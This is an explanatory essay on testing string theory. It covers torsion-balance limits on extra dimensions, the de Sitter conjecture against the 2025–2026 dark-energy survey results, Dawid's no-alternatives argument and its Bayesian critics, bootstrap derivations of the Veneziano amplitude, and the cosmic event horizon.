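String theory does not fix the size of its six extra dimensions. A large enough one would change the force of gravity at short distances. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance because it spreads over the surface of a sphere, which has two dimensions. At distances smaller than the extra dimension, gravity has one more direction to spread into, so it weakens with the cube of the distance. We would not have noticed the extra dimension in other ways if only gravity can spread into it and the particles of the Standard Model cannot leave a three-dimensional surface, or brane.

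Experimenters look for a departure from Newton's law of the form

V(r) = −(G m₁m₂ / r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ)),

where V is the gravitational energy of two masses a distance r apart, α is the strength of the extra force compared with ordinary gravity and λ is its range. A single circular extra dimension gives α = 2 and a range equal to the circle's radius, as long as r is not much smaller than that radius.

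The most sensitive tests at these distances use a torsion balance, a patterned metal disc that hangs from a thin fibre. A second disc with a matching pattern rotates just below it, and its gravity twists the hanging disc back and forth. A metal foil between the discs blocks electric forces. In 2020 a group at the University of Washington brought the discs to within 52 micrometres of each other, less than the width of a typical hair, and found the twist that Newton's law predicts. The result limits any extra force as strong as gravity to a range below 38.6 micrometres, and a single circular extra dimension to a radius of at most about 30 micrometres.

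Neither limit counts against string theory, because most string models have extra dimensions far smaller than either. The Planck length is about 10³⁰ times smaller than the experimental limit. The experiment tests an auxiliary hypothesis about the size of the extra dimensions.

In 2022 Miguel Montero, Cumrun Vafa and Irene Valenzuela gave a reason to expect an extra dimension not much smaller than the limit. They started from a swampland conjecture that a very small vacuum energy comes with a tower of very light particles. An extra dimension produces such a tower because motion around it looks like mass to anyone who cannot see the dimension, and a larger circle gives lighter particles. They argued that the lightest mass in the tower should be roughly the fourth root of the density of dark energy, the unknown energy that speeds up the expansion of the universe. This mass corresponds to a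 length of about 90 micrometres, multiplied by an undetermined factor that they expected to be well below one. They arrived at one extra dimension of around a micrometre, which they called the dark dimension. There can be only one of this size, because with two, particles trapped around neutron stars would have kept the stars hotter than astronomers observe.

If a torsion balance showed gravity changing in the expected way at a few micrometres, that would be strong evidence for an extra dimension but weaker evidence for strings, since theories can have large extra dimensions without strings. If experiments found no change down to a tenth of a micrometre or less, the dark dimension would be hard to defend. The mistake could be in the conjecture, the fourth-root relation or the estimate of the unknown factor, and string theory with smaller dimensions would be unaffected.

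Large extra dimensions also lower the energy at which gravity becomes strong. If n dimensions have size R, that energy M satisfies roughly

M^(n+2) × Rⁿ ≈ M_P²,

in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal 1. Here M_P is the reduced Planck mass, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ GeV. One dimension of a micrometre gives M ≈ 10⁹ GeV. A collider ring with the Large Hadron Collider's magnets would need to be almost two million kilometres around to reach it, about five times the distance to the Moon. That is tiny next to the 2,500 light years needed for the Planck energy.

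If all six extra dimensions were about as large as a proton, M would be around 10 TeV, and the string scale could be low enough for the Large Hadron Collider to reach. A quark and a gluon (the particle that carries the strong force) could then merge into a particle from the first heavy level of the string tower, which would decay into two jets of particles. In 2019 the CMS detector team reported no peak in the number of jet pairs and excluded these string particles below 7.9 TeV. This result rules out the string models that are easiest to test, but the string scale could still lie anywhere between the CMS limit and the Planck energy, which is fifteen powers of ten higher.

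### A rule against constant dark energy

Dark energy makes up about 69% of the energy in the universe, according to *Dark energy from string theory* (Andriot, 2026). The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. The most studied alternative is quintessence, a field that fills space and slowly loses energy as it changes. The field behaves like a ball on a slope. The height of the slope represents the field's potential V, the energy the field has when it is not changing.

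In string theory the sizes and shapes of the extra dimensions appear to us as fields of this kind. A cosmological constant requires the fields to rest at a place where V is positive and the slope is zero. A universe that contains only a positive cosmological constant is called de Sitter space, after the astronomer Willem de Sitter. The de Sitter conjecture, which theorists proposed in 2018, states that in any theory of quantum gravity

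|∇V| ≥ s₁ V / M_P,

where |∇V| is the steepness of the slope and s₁ is a positive number. At a flat place the left side is zero. If V is positive, the right side is greater than zero, so the inequality fails. The conjecture therefore rules out every flat place with positive energy, and with it a true cosmological constant.

Theorists soon relaxed the rule. The refined version allows a flat slope if it curves downward steeply enough in some direction, with a curvature of at most −s₂V/M_P², where s₂ is another positive number. A ball could then balance for a while on top of a sharp hill, but it could not rest in a valley, where the ground curves upward in every direction. Likewise, dark energy could stay nearly constant for some time, but it would eventually change.

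The conjecture conflicts with a lot of earlier work in string theory. From the early 2000s theorists proposed several ways to build valleys with positive energy, partly to explain dark energy, and these supply many of the vacua in the landscape. Each construction relies on a calculation that leaves out corrections assumed to be small. Andriot reports that in most cases these corrections are unknown, uncomputed or too large to ignore, and that no well-controlled construction exists. The lack of one is a reason to take the conjecture seriously, but it could just mean that the calculations are hard. Lehnert adds that theorists have tested most swampland conjectures only where the fields take extreme values, and our universe may not be in such a region.

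The number s₁ also matters for any test. Theorists expect it to be around 1 but have not derived it. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and a cosmological constant has w = −1 exactly. For a field with energy of motion K,

w = (K − V) / (K + V),

so a field that moves slowly has w just above −1. If the field started at rest and the slope is s₁V/M_P throughout, a standard approximation gives 1 + w ≈ 0.15 × s₁² today. With s₁ = 1, w is now about −0.85. With s₁ = 0.1, it is −0.9985, which current surveys could not tell apart from a cosmological constant. A theorist who accepts a small enough s₁ can keep the conjecture whatever the surveys find.

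### The evidence that dark energy is changing

Since 2024 some observations have suggested that w is not constant. The main ones come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which uses a telescope in Arizona to measure the distances of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light years apart, after allowing for later expansion, than a little closer together or farther apart. By measuring how large this separation looks at different times in the past, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding.

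To look for a change, they usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. DESI's ruler alone does not fix both numbers well, so astronomers combine it with the cosmic microwave background and with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are.

Physicists express the strength of the evidence that dark energy is changing in standard deviations, or σ. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 3σ about once in 370 trials and one of at least 5σ about once in 1.7 million. Physicists normally ask for 5σ before announcing a discovery.

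*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) lists the results that the DESI team reported in 2025. Three large analyses followed in 2026. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) uses the full data set from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), a separate project with a telescope in Chile. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) adds a more precise measurement of the distant universe from the light that hydrogen gas absorbs. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges two collections of supernovae into a sample of 2,884.

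| Analysis | Data | Deviation from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| DESI team, 2025 | DESI and microwave background | 3.1σ |
| DESI team, 2025 | The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ |
| DESI team, 2025 | The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ |
| DESI team, 2025 | The same, with DES supernovae | 4.2σ |
| Abbott and colleagues, May 2026 | DES alone | 2.2σ |
| Abbott and colleagues, May 2026 | DES and DESI | 2.3σ |
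| Abbott and colleagues, May 2026 | DES, DESI and microwave background | 3.0σ |
| Abbott and colleagues, May 2026 | The same, without supernovae | 2.6σ |
| Adame and colleagues, July 2026 | DESI and microwave background | 2.7σ |
| Adame and colleagues, July 2026 | The same, with supernovae | 3.2σ |
| Camilleri and colleagues, September 2026 | DESI, DES galaxies, microwave background and merged supernovae | 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistical method |

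The largest deviation, 4.2σ, fell to 3.2σ when astronomers reanalysed the DES supernovae with a better brightness calibration and an exact treatment of dust instead of an approximation. Camilleri and colleagues point out that the supernova results alone moved by less than 0.2σ. This small shift had a large effect once astronomers combined the supernova data with the other data sets.

New estimates of the masses of the galaxies where the supernovae exploded raised the Pantheon+ figure from 2.8σ to 3.2σ and lowered the Union3 figure from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. Anchordoqui and Lüst think this convergence strengthens the case against a constant. However, the collections share many supernovae, and every combination uses the same microwave background data. The results near 3σ are therefore not independent, and we cannot multiply their likelihood ratios.

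Some later analyses give less support to changing dark energy. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses South Pole Telescope data, finds less than 3σ for two of the three supernova collections. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports w = −1.12, with an uncertainty of more than 0.2, using only the clustering of galaxies and the bending of their light. This agrees with a cosmological constant (w = −1) but is too imprecise to exclude much. The choice of formula matters less. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how w changes and still found about 3σ with the recalibrated DES supernovae.

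The evidence also looks weaker as a likelihood ratio. A constant has no adjustable numbers for w, while the rival formula has two, so its probability is spread over many histories that did not happen. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites a comparison that takes this into account and favours a constant by about 1.8 to 1. Camilleri and colleagues use a similar method and find a weak preference for a changing w. These ratios depend on which values of w₀ and wₐ seemed plausible beforehand, but neither would change anyone's view much. The *E-value* paper adds that the DESI team repeats the same test with each release of data, which makes a high figure more likely to appear by chance.

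Abbott and colleagues left out each kind of measurement in turn and always found a deviation in the same direction, between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, which favours a real change. Schilling (2026) reports in *Dark energy could be fading* that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe is not expanding as expected. But these deviations are well short of the 5σ needed for a discovery. According to *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026), data from DESI and the microwave background would reach only 3.9σ even if the survey were extended, so getting to 5σ will take more supernovae. The paper proposes measuring thousands that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will find.

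Even a confirmed change in dark energy might not be the kind that the de Sitter conjecture requires. The best fit of Camilleri and colleagues has w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. These values give w = −1.16 when the universe was half its present size, with w rising past −1 when it reached about 77%. A value below −1 means that dark energy becomes denser as space expands. A single rolling field cannot do this, because its energy of motion is never negative. Another swampland conjecture on Lehnert's list also forbids values below −1, so the best fit, taken literally, contradicts that conjecture while supporting the de Sitter conjecture.

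Anchordoqui and Lüst answer that the formula for w is only an approximation. They point to models in which a field rolls off a steep hilltop and w never drops below −1, yet which agree with DESI's data. García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026) are more cautious, finding in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* that current data can barely distinguish quintessence from a constant. Models in which the field also interacts with gravity fit somewhat better, but they predict an additional force that Solar System measurements already constrain. Physicists also proposed rolling fields long before the conjecture, and the idea does not depend on strings. Confirming that dark energy changes would therefore make the conjecture more probable, but it would raise the probability of string theory much less.

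### What a failed conjecture would cost

If increasingly precise surveys instead keep finding that w is −1, a sceptic can object that string theorists would simply drop the de Sitter conjecture and return to the constructions with a cosmological constant, which many of them never gave up. They could use the conjecture to explain a changing w and the constructions to explain one that stays at −1. Popper complained that Adler's theory could explain both the man who drowns a child and the man who saves one, and string theory seems to be in the same position with dark energy.

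One reply is that a physicist who drops the conjecture should also become less confident in string theory. Suppose string theory and its rivals start at even odds, and a physicist is 70% sure that string theory implies the conjecture, with a value of s₁ large enough to measure. Finding that w is constant would eliminate that 70% of string theory's probability. If the rest of string theory predicts a constant w as strongly as the rivals do, the probability of string theory falls from 50% to 23%. The drop is smaller for someone who doubted the conjecture from the start, but it is zero only for someone who gave the conjecture no chance. It would be unreasonable to treat the conjecture as a firm prediction while the data look favourable and as a guess once they don't.

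The other reply is that theorists may eventually prove the conjecture. If they determined the size of s₁ and proved that string theory forbids a cosmological constant, they could no longer drop the rule without dropping the theory. Lehnert cites James Halverson and Paul Langacker's view that observing something firmly in the swampland would rule out string theory. But Lehnert thinks current cosmological observations cannot do so, because the conjectures are least secure in the conditions that cosmologists observe.

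The sceptic is right about the present, because no one has proved the de Sitter conjecture. But proving it requires a calculation rather than a telescope a trillion times more powerful, so the obstacle differs from the one that prevents tests of the string tower. A calculation could also refute the conjecture without any observation, by showing that a single valley with positive energy exists with every correction under control.

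## Arguments for string theory that use no experiment

Many string theorists trust their theory even though nobody can observe its tower of heavy particles and nobody has proved the swampland conjectures. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) treats this confidence as an example of scientists holding on to a theory after experiments have gone against it.

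According to Quanta Magazine, Richard Dawid, a physicist who retrained as a philosopher, began to wonder about string theorists' confidence in their theory while he was among them at Berkeley in the late 1990s. He concluded that they were relying on a kind of evidence that philosophers had neglected. He calls the method meta-empirical assessment, which means judging an untested theory by facts about the research process.

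### Evidence from how the research has gone

General relativity has passed many tests, but that does not guarantee it will pass the next one. Another theory could fit all the existing data and still predict a different result for the next test. Physicists trust general relativity's prediction because they know of no such theory and suspect that none exists. Dawid points out that general relativity itself cannot justify this suspicion, so the justification has to come from observations about research, such as how hard people have looked for alternatives. He thinks similar observations can support a theory that has passed no tests.

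*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) sets out three arguments of this kind. The no-alternatives argument starts from the fact that physicists have found no other theory that solves the same problem, despite a long, intensive search. For string theory, the problem is to describe gravity and the other forces in a single quantum theory.

The argument from unexpected explanations applies when a theory designed for one problem turns out to solve others. Each theory should solve several problems on average if there are many problems and only a few possible theories, but we have no reason to expect this if there are far more theories than problems. String theorists point to the entropy of black holes, a measure of how many internal arrangements a black hole can have, which their theory explains although nobody designed it to. They also point to a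 mathematical translation between string theory and certain theories of particles. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so string theory's result there agrees with another calculation rather than with an observation.

The argument that Dawid calls meta-inductive is based on the past success of similar theories. The Standard Model also had no known rival in its early years, and experiments later confirmed it.

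Dawid concedes that none of these arguments is strong on its own. Physicists may have found no alternatives because they are not clever enough. The success of an older theory is only relevant if the new one resembles it. And a theory may solve several problems because the problems are connected at a deeper level, in a way that has nothing to do with the theory. But all three support the same hypothesis, that few possible theories fit what we know, and each can make up for a weakness in another. For example, if theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, physicists are probably not overlooking many good alternatives. Dawid thinks string theory needs all three arguments because it is much harder to understand than its predecessors.

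He leaves out beauty and gut feeling because nobody can measure them and no observation links them to success. He also doubts that a theory gains support by inspiring new mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and Peter Tait proposed that atoms were knotted whirlpools in the ether, a fluid that physicists believed filled space. Helge Kragh told the Munich workshop that their theory's rich mathematics had fascinated people, but there is no ether and atoms are not whirlpools.

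Dawid's method also cannot support belief in something that has no effects. He asks whether a theory is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a certain range, such as up to a given energy. A theory that adds an undetectable second world to string theory is viable exactly when string theory is. Searching for alternatives therefore gives no reason to believe in the second world.

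### How the formal argument works

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, used probability theory to prove that failing to find a rival to a theory can support that theory. String theory doesn't predict whether physicists will find a rival to it, so the proof introduces a hidden variable, the number of possible rivals, which affects both how likely the theory is to be right and whether the search finds a rival.

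Let T mean that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F that researchers have found no rival. Y is the unknown number of rivals. To count as a rival, a theory must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. D measures how difficult rivals are to find, given the problem and the researchers' abilities. The proof makes five assumptions:

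1. Once we know the number of rivals, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about T.
2. The number of rivals and the difficulty of finding them are independent.
3. Having more rivals never makes it more likely that researchers find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more rivals never makes T more probable.
5. At least two numbers of rivals are possible, and the smaller one makes both T and F more probable, at least at some level of difficulty.

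It follows that

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all values of i, j and k. Here yᵢ is the probability that there are exactly i rivals, and dⱼ is the probability of difficulty level j. The probability of T with i rivals is tᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is the probability of finding none of i rivals at difficulty j.

Neither bracket can be negative if i is smaller than k, and neither can be positive if i is larger. Their product is therefore never negative, and the fifth assumption ensures that it is positive at least once. The left side is then greater than zero, so T is more probable after the failed search than before.

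The proof works even for a sceptic who thinks there are always infinitely many possible theories, as long as the sceptic is not completely certain of this. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version without the second assumption, which is useful because a hard problem might well have fewer solutions. But *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, a short reply, objects that the proof begs the question, because it cannot persuade anyone who did not already accept support of this kind. The theorem does assume that the number of rivals links the search to the theory's chances. Its assumptions are hard to deny, but they leave open how large the effect is.

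### How much a failed search is worth

Suppose a theory has either no rivals or four, and physicists initially give "no rivals" a 20% chance. If it has no rivals, the theory must be right. If it has four, we assume all five theories are equally likely to be right, so it has a 20% chance. Its overall probability of being right is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%.

Now suppose physicists have a 50% chance of finding each rival over several decades. If there are four rivals, they would miss them all with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Finding none is therefore 16 times as likely if there are no rivals as if there are four. If they find none, the probability of no rivals rises from 20% to 80%, and the theory's probability rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84%.

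If physicists instead have only a 5% chance of finding each rival, they would miss all four 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises the theory's probability only from 36% to 39%.

| Initial chance of no rivals | Chance of finding each rival | Theory's probability before the search | After finding no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 39% |
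| 1% | 50% | 21% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 21% | 21% |

Nobody knows how good physicists are at finding rivals. If we start with a 20% chance that there are no rivals and consider a good search and a poor one equally likely, finding none raises the theory's probability from 36% to 49%. It also raises the probability that the search was poor from 50% to 77%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can support the claim that the task is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory.

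The philosopher Tushar Menon argued that the no-alternatives argument is strong only if we choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of rivals. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful field of research. The table shows why they disagree. Even a good search that finds no rivals gives a theory little support if the starting probability that none exist is 1%.

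The Standard Model's success could justify a higher starting value. Suppose the Standard Model faced the same number of unknown rivals as string theory does. It was certain to succeed if there were no rivals and had a 20% chance if there were four. Its success raises the probability of no rivals from 20% to 56%, and string theory's from 36% to 64%, before anyone has searched for a rival to string theory. A poor search that finds none adds only four more percentage points. Most of the support therefore comes from treating the two theories as alike. An important difference is that experimenters were testing the Standard Model while theorists developed it, whereas string theorists have had to work without such corrections.

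Dawid's strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, the process that gives particles mass. Nearly all particle physicists trusted it before anyone detected the Higgs boson, but experiments had already supported the theory that the mechanism belonged to.

### Deriving the string formula

A failed search for rivals to string theory is weaker evidence than a proof that none exist. Some theorists are working towards such a proof with a method called the bootstrap. They start with every possible formula for what happens when particles collide, impose general principles and see which formulas remain.

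These formulas are called scattering amplitudes, and the square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of an outcome. For two particles that collide and produce two particles, the amplitude depends on two quantities. One is s, the square of the collision energy. The other is t, which becomes more negative the more momentum the particles transfer to each other. Veneziano's 1968 formula, now called the Veneziano amplitude, is

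A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t),

with energies measured in units of the string scale. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers other than whole numbers, and it becomes infinite at 0, −1, −2 and so on. The amplitude is therefore infinite at s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the collision has exactly the energy needed to form a particle in the string tower. Swapping s and t leaves the formula unchanged, a property called crossing symmetry.

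Level n of the tower contributes to the amplitude with a strength of

(t + 1)(t + 2) … (t + n) / n!

At t = −2 the factor (t + 2) is zero, so no level from the second upward contributes. Likewise, only a finite number of levels contribute at each negative whole number.

Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, assumed that cancellations like these occur at some infinite list of values of t, without specifying which. Requiring crossing symmetry then gives roughly 10,000 equations for 300 unknowns in the first 100 levels. Such a system usually has no solution, but this one has a family of solutions with three adjustable numbers. One number must take its string value to avoid negative probabilities, and the other two must take theirs if the amplitude falls off fast enough at high energy, which leaves only the Veneziano amplitude.

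In *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025), Cheung and colleagues removed the need to assume the cancellations. They started from principles that most physicists accept, such as Einstein's relativity and the rule that probabilities cannot be negative, and used the tree-level approximation. This approximation keeps only the simplest exchanges of particles and is accurate when the particles interact weakly. In it, the amplitude at high energy and fixed t behaves like s raised to a power α(t). They proved that the contributions from very high levels of any such tower must vanish where α(t) equals certain negative whole numbers.

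Two further assumptions single out string theory:

- **Ultrasoft high-energy behaviour:** α(t) decreases without limit as t becomes more negative. Particles that transfer enough momentum therefore have an amplitude that falls faster than any chosen power of the energy.
- **Minimal zeros:** the contribution of each level vanishes only at the values of t where consistency requires it to.

Ultrasoftness means that α(t) passes through infinitely many negative whole numbers, so infinitely many zeros are required. If there are no other zeros, each level's contribution must be a product of factors of the form α(t) + r, where r is a whole number. Cheung and colleagues compared how fast this product grows from level to level with how fast it must grow to match the high-energy behaviour. The two rates agree only if α(t) is a straight line, which means that the squared masses are evenly spaced and the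 highest spin rises by one at each level. The Veneziano amplitude is the only ultrasoft formula with these properties.

Similar reasoning leads to the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude, the corresponding formula for closed loops of string, which include gravitons. Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude*, had already found a family of variants by dropping ultrasoftness. These variants behave no better than general relativity as energy rises at fixed momentum transfer, so they do not solve the problem that string theory is supposed to solve.

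*Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) proves that the Veneziano amplitude is unique, but the proof assumes "some additional stringy input" as well as general principles. This input can be either a relation between string amplitudes with the particles in different orders, or a rule about where amplitudes vanish or split into simpler pieces.

Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, asked whether low-energy properties are enough to identify string theory. They studied the strength of the first correction to ordinary collisions between force-carrying particles such as gluons. Computer calculations suggested that string theory might give the smallest correction that the general principles allow, once a few other quantities are fixed at their string values. The calculated minimum was within about one part in 10,000 of the string value.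 But they then constructed two amplitudes with the same evenly spaced squared masses as string theory and an even smaller correction. Adding a strong form of ultrasoftness ruled out both. The smallest possible correction was then π²/6 in string units, which only the Veneziano amplitude reaches.

### Whether nature must obey the assumptions

The assumptions together imply the string formula, so the formula is at least as likely to be true as the assumptions are to all be true. A physicist who is sure of the general principles, gives ultrasoftness a 60% chance, and gives minimal zeros a 50% chance if ultrasoftness holds should give the formula at least a 30% chance. The 60% and 50% estimates do not come from the proofs.

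No established principle requires ultrasoftness. No theory of point particles is ultrasoft, including the Standard Model. The theory of quarks that replaced the string description of the strong force has only limited softness, so someone who had assumed ultrasoftness in 1968 would have derived the wrong theory of that force. There is a better reason to expect ultrasoftness in a theory of gravity, because the infinities in other approaches come from behaviour at high energy, but a theory could avoid those infinities in some other way.

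The assumption of minimal zeros is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues call it their "least conservative condition" and say that extra zeros would be consistent. They can relax it a little, for example by allowing extra zeros that are far fewer than the required ones. They defend the condition because it picks out the simplest consistent amplitude, but nature is not always as simple as it could be. The Standard Model contains three copies of each type of matter particle, although ordinary matter needs only one.

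These arguments may also be circular, because theorists chose many of the assumptions by studying the string formula. Cheung, Hillman and Remmen say they looked for hints in string amplitudes, and Wan and colleagues took their softness condition from a relation between open and closed strings. The proofs are still informative because their conclusions go well beyond the assumptions. Ultrasoftness and minimal zeros are defined without reference to strings or evenly spaced squared masses.

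Even if every assumption holds, the result fixes only certain amplitudes in the tree-level approximation. It does not establish a complete theory of gravity or select one vacuum from the landscape. An earlier argument for uniqueness, from 2016, also gives reason for caution. It relied on a pattern of zeros that its proponents believed to be universal, but theorists later found many amplitudes that violate it.

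### The Munich workshop

In December 2015, about 100 physicists, philosophers and historians met for three days at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich to discuss whether arguments like Dawid's could justify trust in a theory. Dawid organised the meeting in response to Ellis and Silk's complaint about untested theories.

Much of the disagreement was about the word "confirmation". Philosophers who use Bayes' rule say that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all. In this sense, to use Rovelli's example, seeing a Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. But to a physicist, a confirmed theory is one that people can rely on. Rovelli complained that string theorists could exploit the ambiguity by saying that their theory had been confirmed. Dawid answered that he had never meant conclusive confirmation. He wrote that no theory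 in any science has reached that status without empirical testing, and that he does not expect one to.

The participants also disagreed about what the arguments were meant to justify. David Gross, who had endorsed Dawid's work at a string theory conference in 2014, proposed that confidence in a theory means "I will continue to work on it". The philosopher Peter Achinstein thought this was a low standard, but Gross said that whether to keep working on a theory was the question that mattered. Quanta Magazine reports that Ellis left satisfied, because he understood Gross to have accepted that Dawid's criteria justify working on string theory but not calling it validated.

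A theory can be worth pursuing even if it is probably false. A 10% chance of finding the correct theory of gravity might justify a career. Dawid accepts that physicists have practical reasons for choosing a topic, including their job prospects and how easy a theory is to develop. But he argues that these reasons often conflict, and that they are decisive only if the competing theories are about equally promising. He also thinks probability matters for its own sake in a field that aims at knowledge. We value knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody can settle it. This is a good reason to ask how probable string theory is, but it does not show that the probability is high.

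### Whether the search was good enough

String theory already has rivals. The best known is loop quantum gravity, Rovelli's own field, which applies quantum theory to gravity without trying to unify it with the other forces. Rovelli points out that supporters of loop quantum gravity, like string theorists, call their theory "the only game in town". Each group is right given its own assumptions about what a theory of gravity must do, and he thinks suitable assumptions can leave any theory without alternatives.

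Dawid answers that the theories address different problems. He describes string theory as starting from the framework of particle physics and adding gravity, while the other approaches have a more modest starting point. No other known theory unifies all the forces. This answer preserves the no-alternatives argument, but the argument now supports string theory only if the forces are in fact unified. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in Munich that physics often advances by giving up assumptions of this kind. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that their theory is the best of the available alternatives.

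Hiring could also distort the search. If young physicists choose string theory because that is where the jobs are, few people will look for rivals, and the failure to find any will mean little. In the numerical example, this corresponds to a 5% rather than a 50% chance of finding each rival. Critics worry that Dawid's arguments would make the problem worse by giving departments a reason to hire even more string theorists. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, replies that his position favours pursuing other research programmes rather than suppressing them. This follows from his argument, since a failed search is strong evidence only if many capable people took part. But for the same reason, we cannot infer much from the lack of alternatives until we know how much effort went into looking for them.

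Even an honest and well-funded search can miss theories that nobody has imagined. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls this the "obvious vulnerability" of the no-alternatives argument. Physicists before Einstein would have found no serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity, but would have been wrong to conclude that none was possible. Dawid replies that we face the same risk whenever we trust a tested theory in a new situation, so the risk is no reason to reject his method altogether. He argues from past success and unexpected explanations that physicists understand a field well enough for their failure to find alternatives to be informative. But a tested theory usually has to extend only a little beyond the existing data, while string theory has to extend from the energies of the Large Hadron Collider to energies up to a million billion times higher.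 That leaves much more room for theories nobody has thought of.

Rovelli also objects that supporters leave out the evidence against the theory. He says string theorists predicted supersymmetric particles at the Large Hadron Collider, black holes in its collisions and a change in gravity below a millimetre, and that experiments found none of them. These were predictions of particular string models, so their failure does not refute string theory. It must still lower the theory's probability, because a success would have raised it. Suppose a physicist gives string theory a 50% probability and thinks the collider had a 60% chance of finding supersymmetric particles if the theory is true and a 30% chance otherwise. Finding none lowers that probability to 36%. As with the de Sitter conjecture, the probability falls less for someone who never thought the theory made the prediction.

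Dawid says the arguments for string theory are no weaker than they were 25 years ago. He may be right about the three arguments from the research process, and the uniqueness proofs have strengthened the no-alternatives argument. But an estimate as high as 98.5% also has to account for the failed predictions and the chance that physicists have overlooked a better theory.

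## Galaxies beyond the cosmic horizon

Physicists still argue over whether string theory is true. Few doubt that the universe is expanding, because that theory has passed many tests, but it too implies that there are things that can never affect us. Most galaxies in the deepest telescope photographs are now so far away that the light they emit today will never reach us. Cosmologists also expect that there are many more galaxies farther away, which nobody has seen at any stage of their history.

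### Two horizons

As space expands, light finds it harder to cover the distance between galaxies. If a is the size of the universe compared with today, then light that travels from time t₁ to time t₂ can reach a galaxy whose present distance is

D = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from t₁ to t₂.

The edge of the observable universe is the farthest distance from which light could, in principle, have reached us since the Big Bang. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 46.4 billion light years. This is more than 13.8 billion light years, even though the universe is 13.8 billion years old, because space kept expanding behind the light as it travelled. With telescopes, we can see only to about 45 billion light years, because the universe was opaque for its first 380,000 years.

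The cosmic event horizon is 16.5 billion light years away. Light emitted today from beyond it will never reach us, and light we emit today will never get past it. The distance is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they were already doing so, light could cover 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 and 2.2 billion in the 12 after that. However long it travelled, the total would never exceed 17.3 billion. The actual limit is slightly lower because the universe is now expanding a little faster than this.

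Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the observable universe that a signal sent today can still reach is

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 4.5%.

Of the observable universe, 95.5% is already out of reach. Ord estimates that about 20 billion of its 400 billion galaxies remain within reach, and that we lose about three more each year. The edge of the observable universe also moves outward by a light year each year, taking in enough matter for about 25 galaxies.

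| Present distance, in billions of light years | What the limit means |
|---|---|
| 16.5 | The farthest galaxy whose present state can ever affect us here |
| 46.4 | The farthest matter that can have affected us so far |
| 62.9 | The farthest matter that anyone who stays here will ever be able to see |
| 79.4 | The farthest matter that anyone who leaves now, at almost the speed of light, could ever see |

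The event horizon limits how much of a galaxy's later history astronomers will ever see. Ellis and Uzan (2016), in *Causal structures in inflation*, stress that it does not limit what astronomers can observe at present.

### A galaxy crosses the event horizon

A galaxy 16.5 billion light years away is crossing the event horizon now. We see it as it was about 10 billion years ago. Since then, the expansion of the universe has stretched the wavelength of its light by a factor of 2.8, and events there appear to us 2.8 times slower. Nothing in the sky marks the crossing, because light the galaxy emitted earlier will keep arriving forever. With Ord's figures for the expansion, the last of this light arrives as follows.

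| When the light leaves the galaxy | When it reaches us | How much longer its wavelength becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years before the crossing | In 48 billion years | 18 times |
| 1 million years before | In about 170 billion years | 17,000 times |
| 1 year before | In about 410 billion years | 17 billion times |

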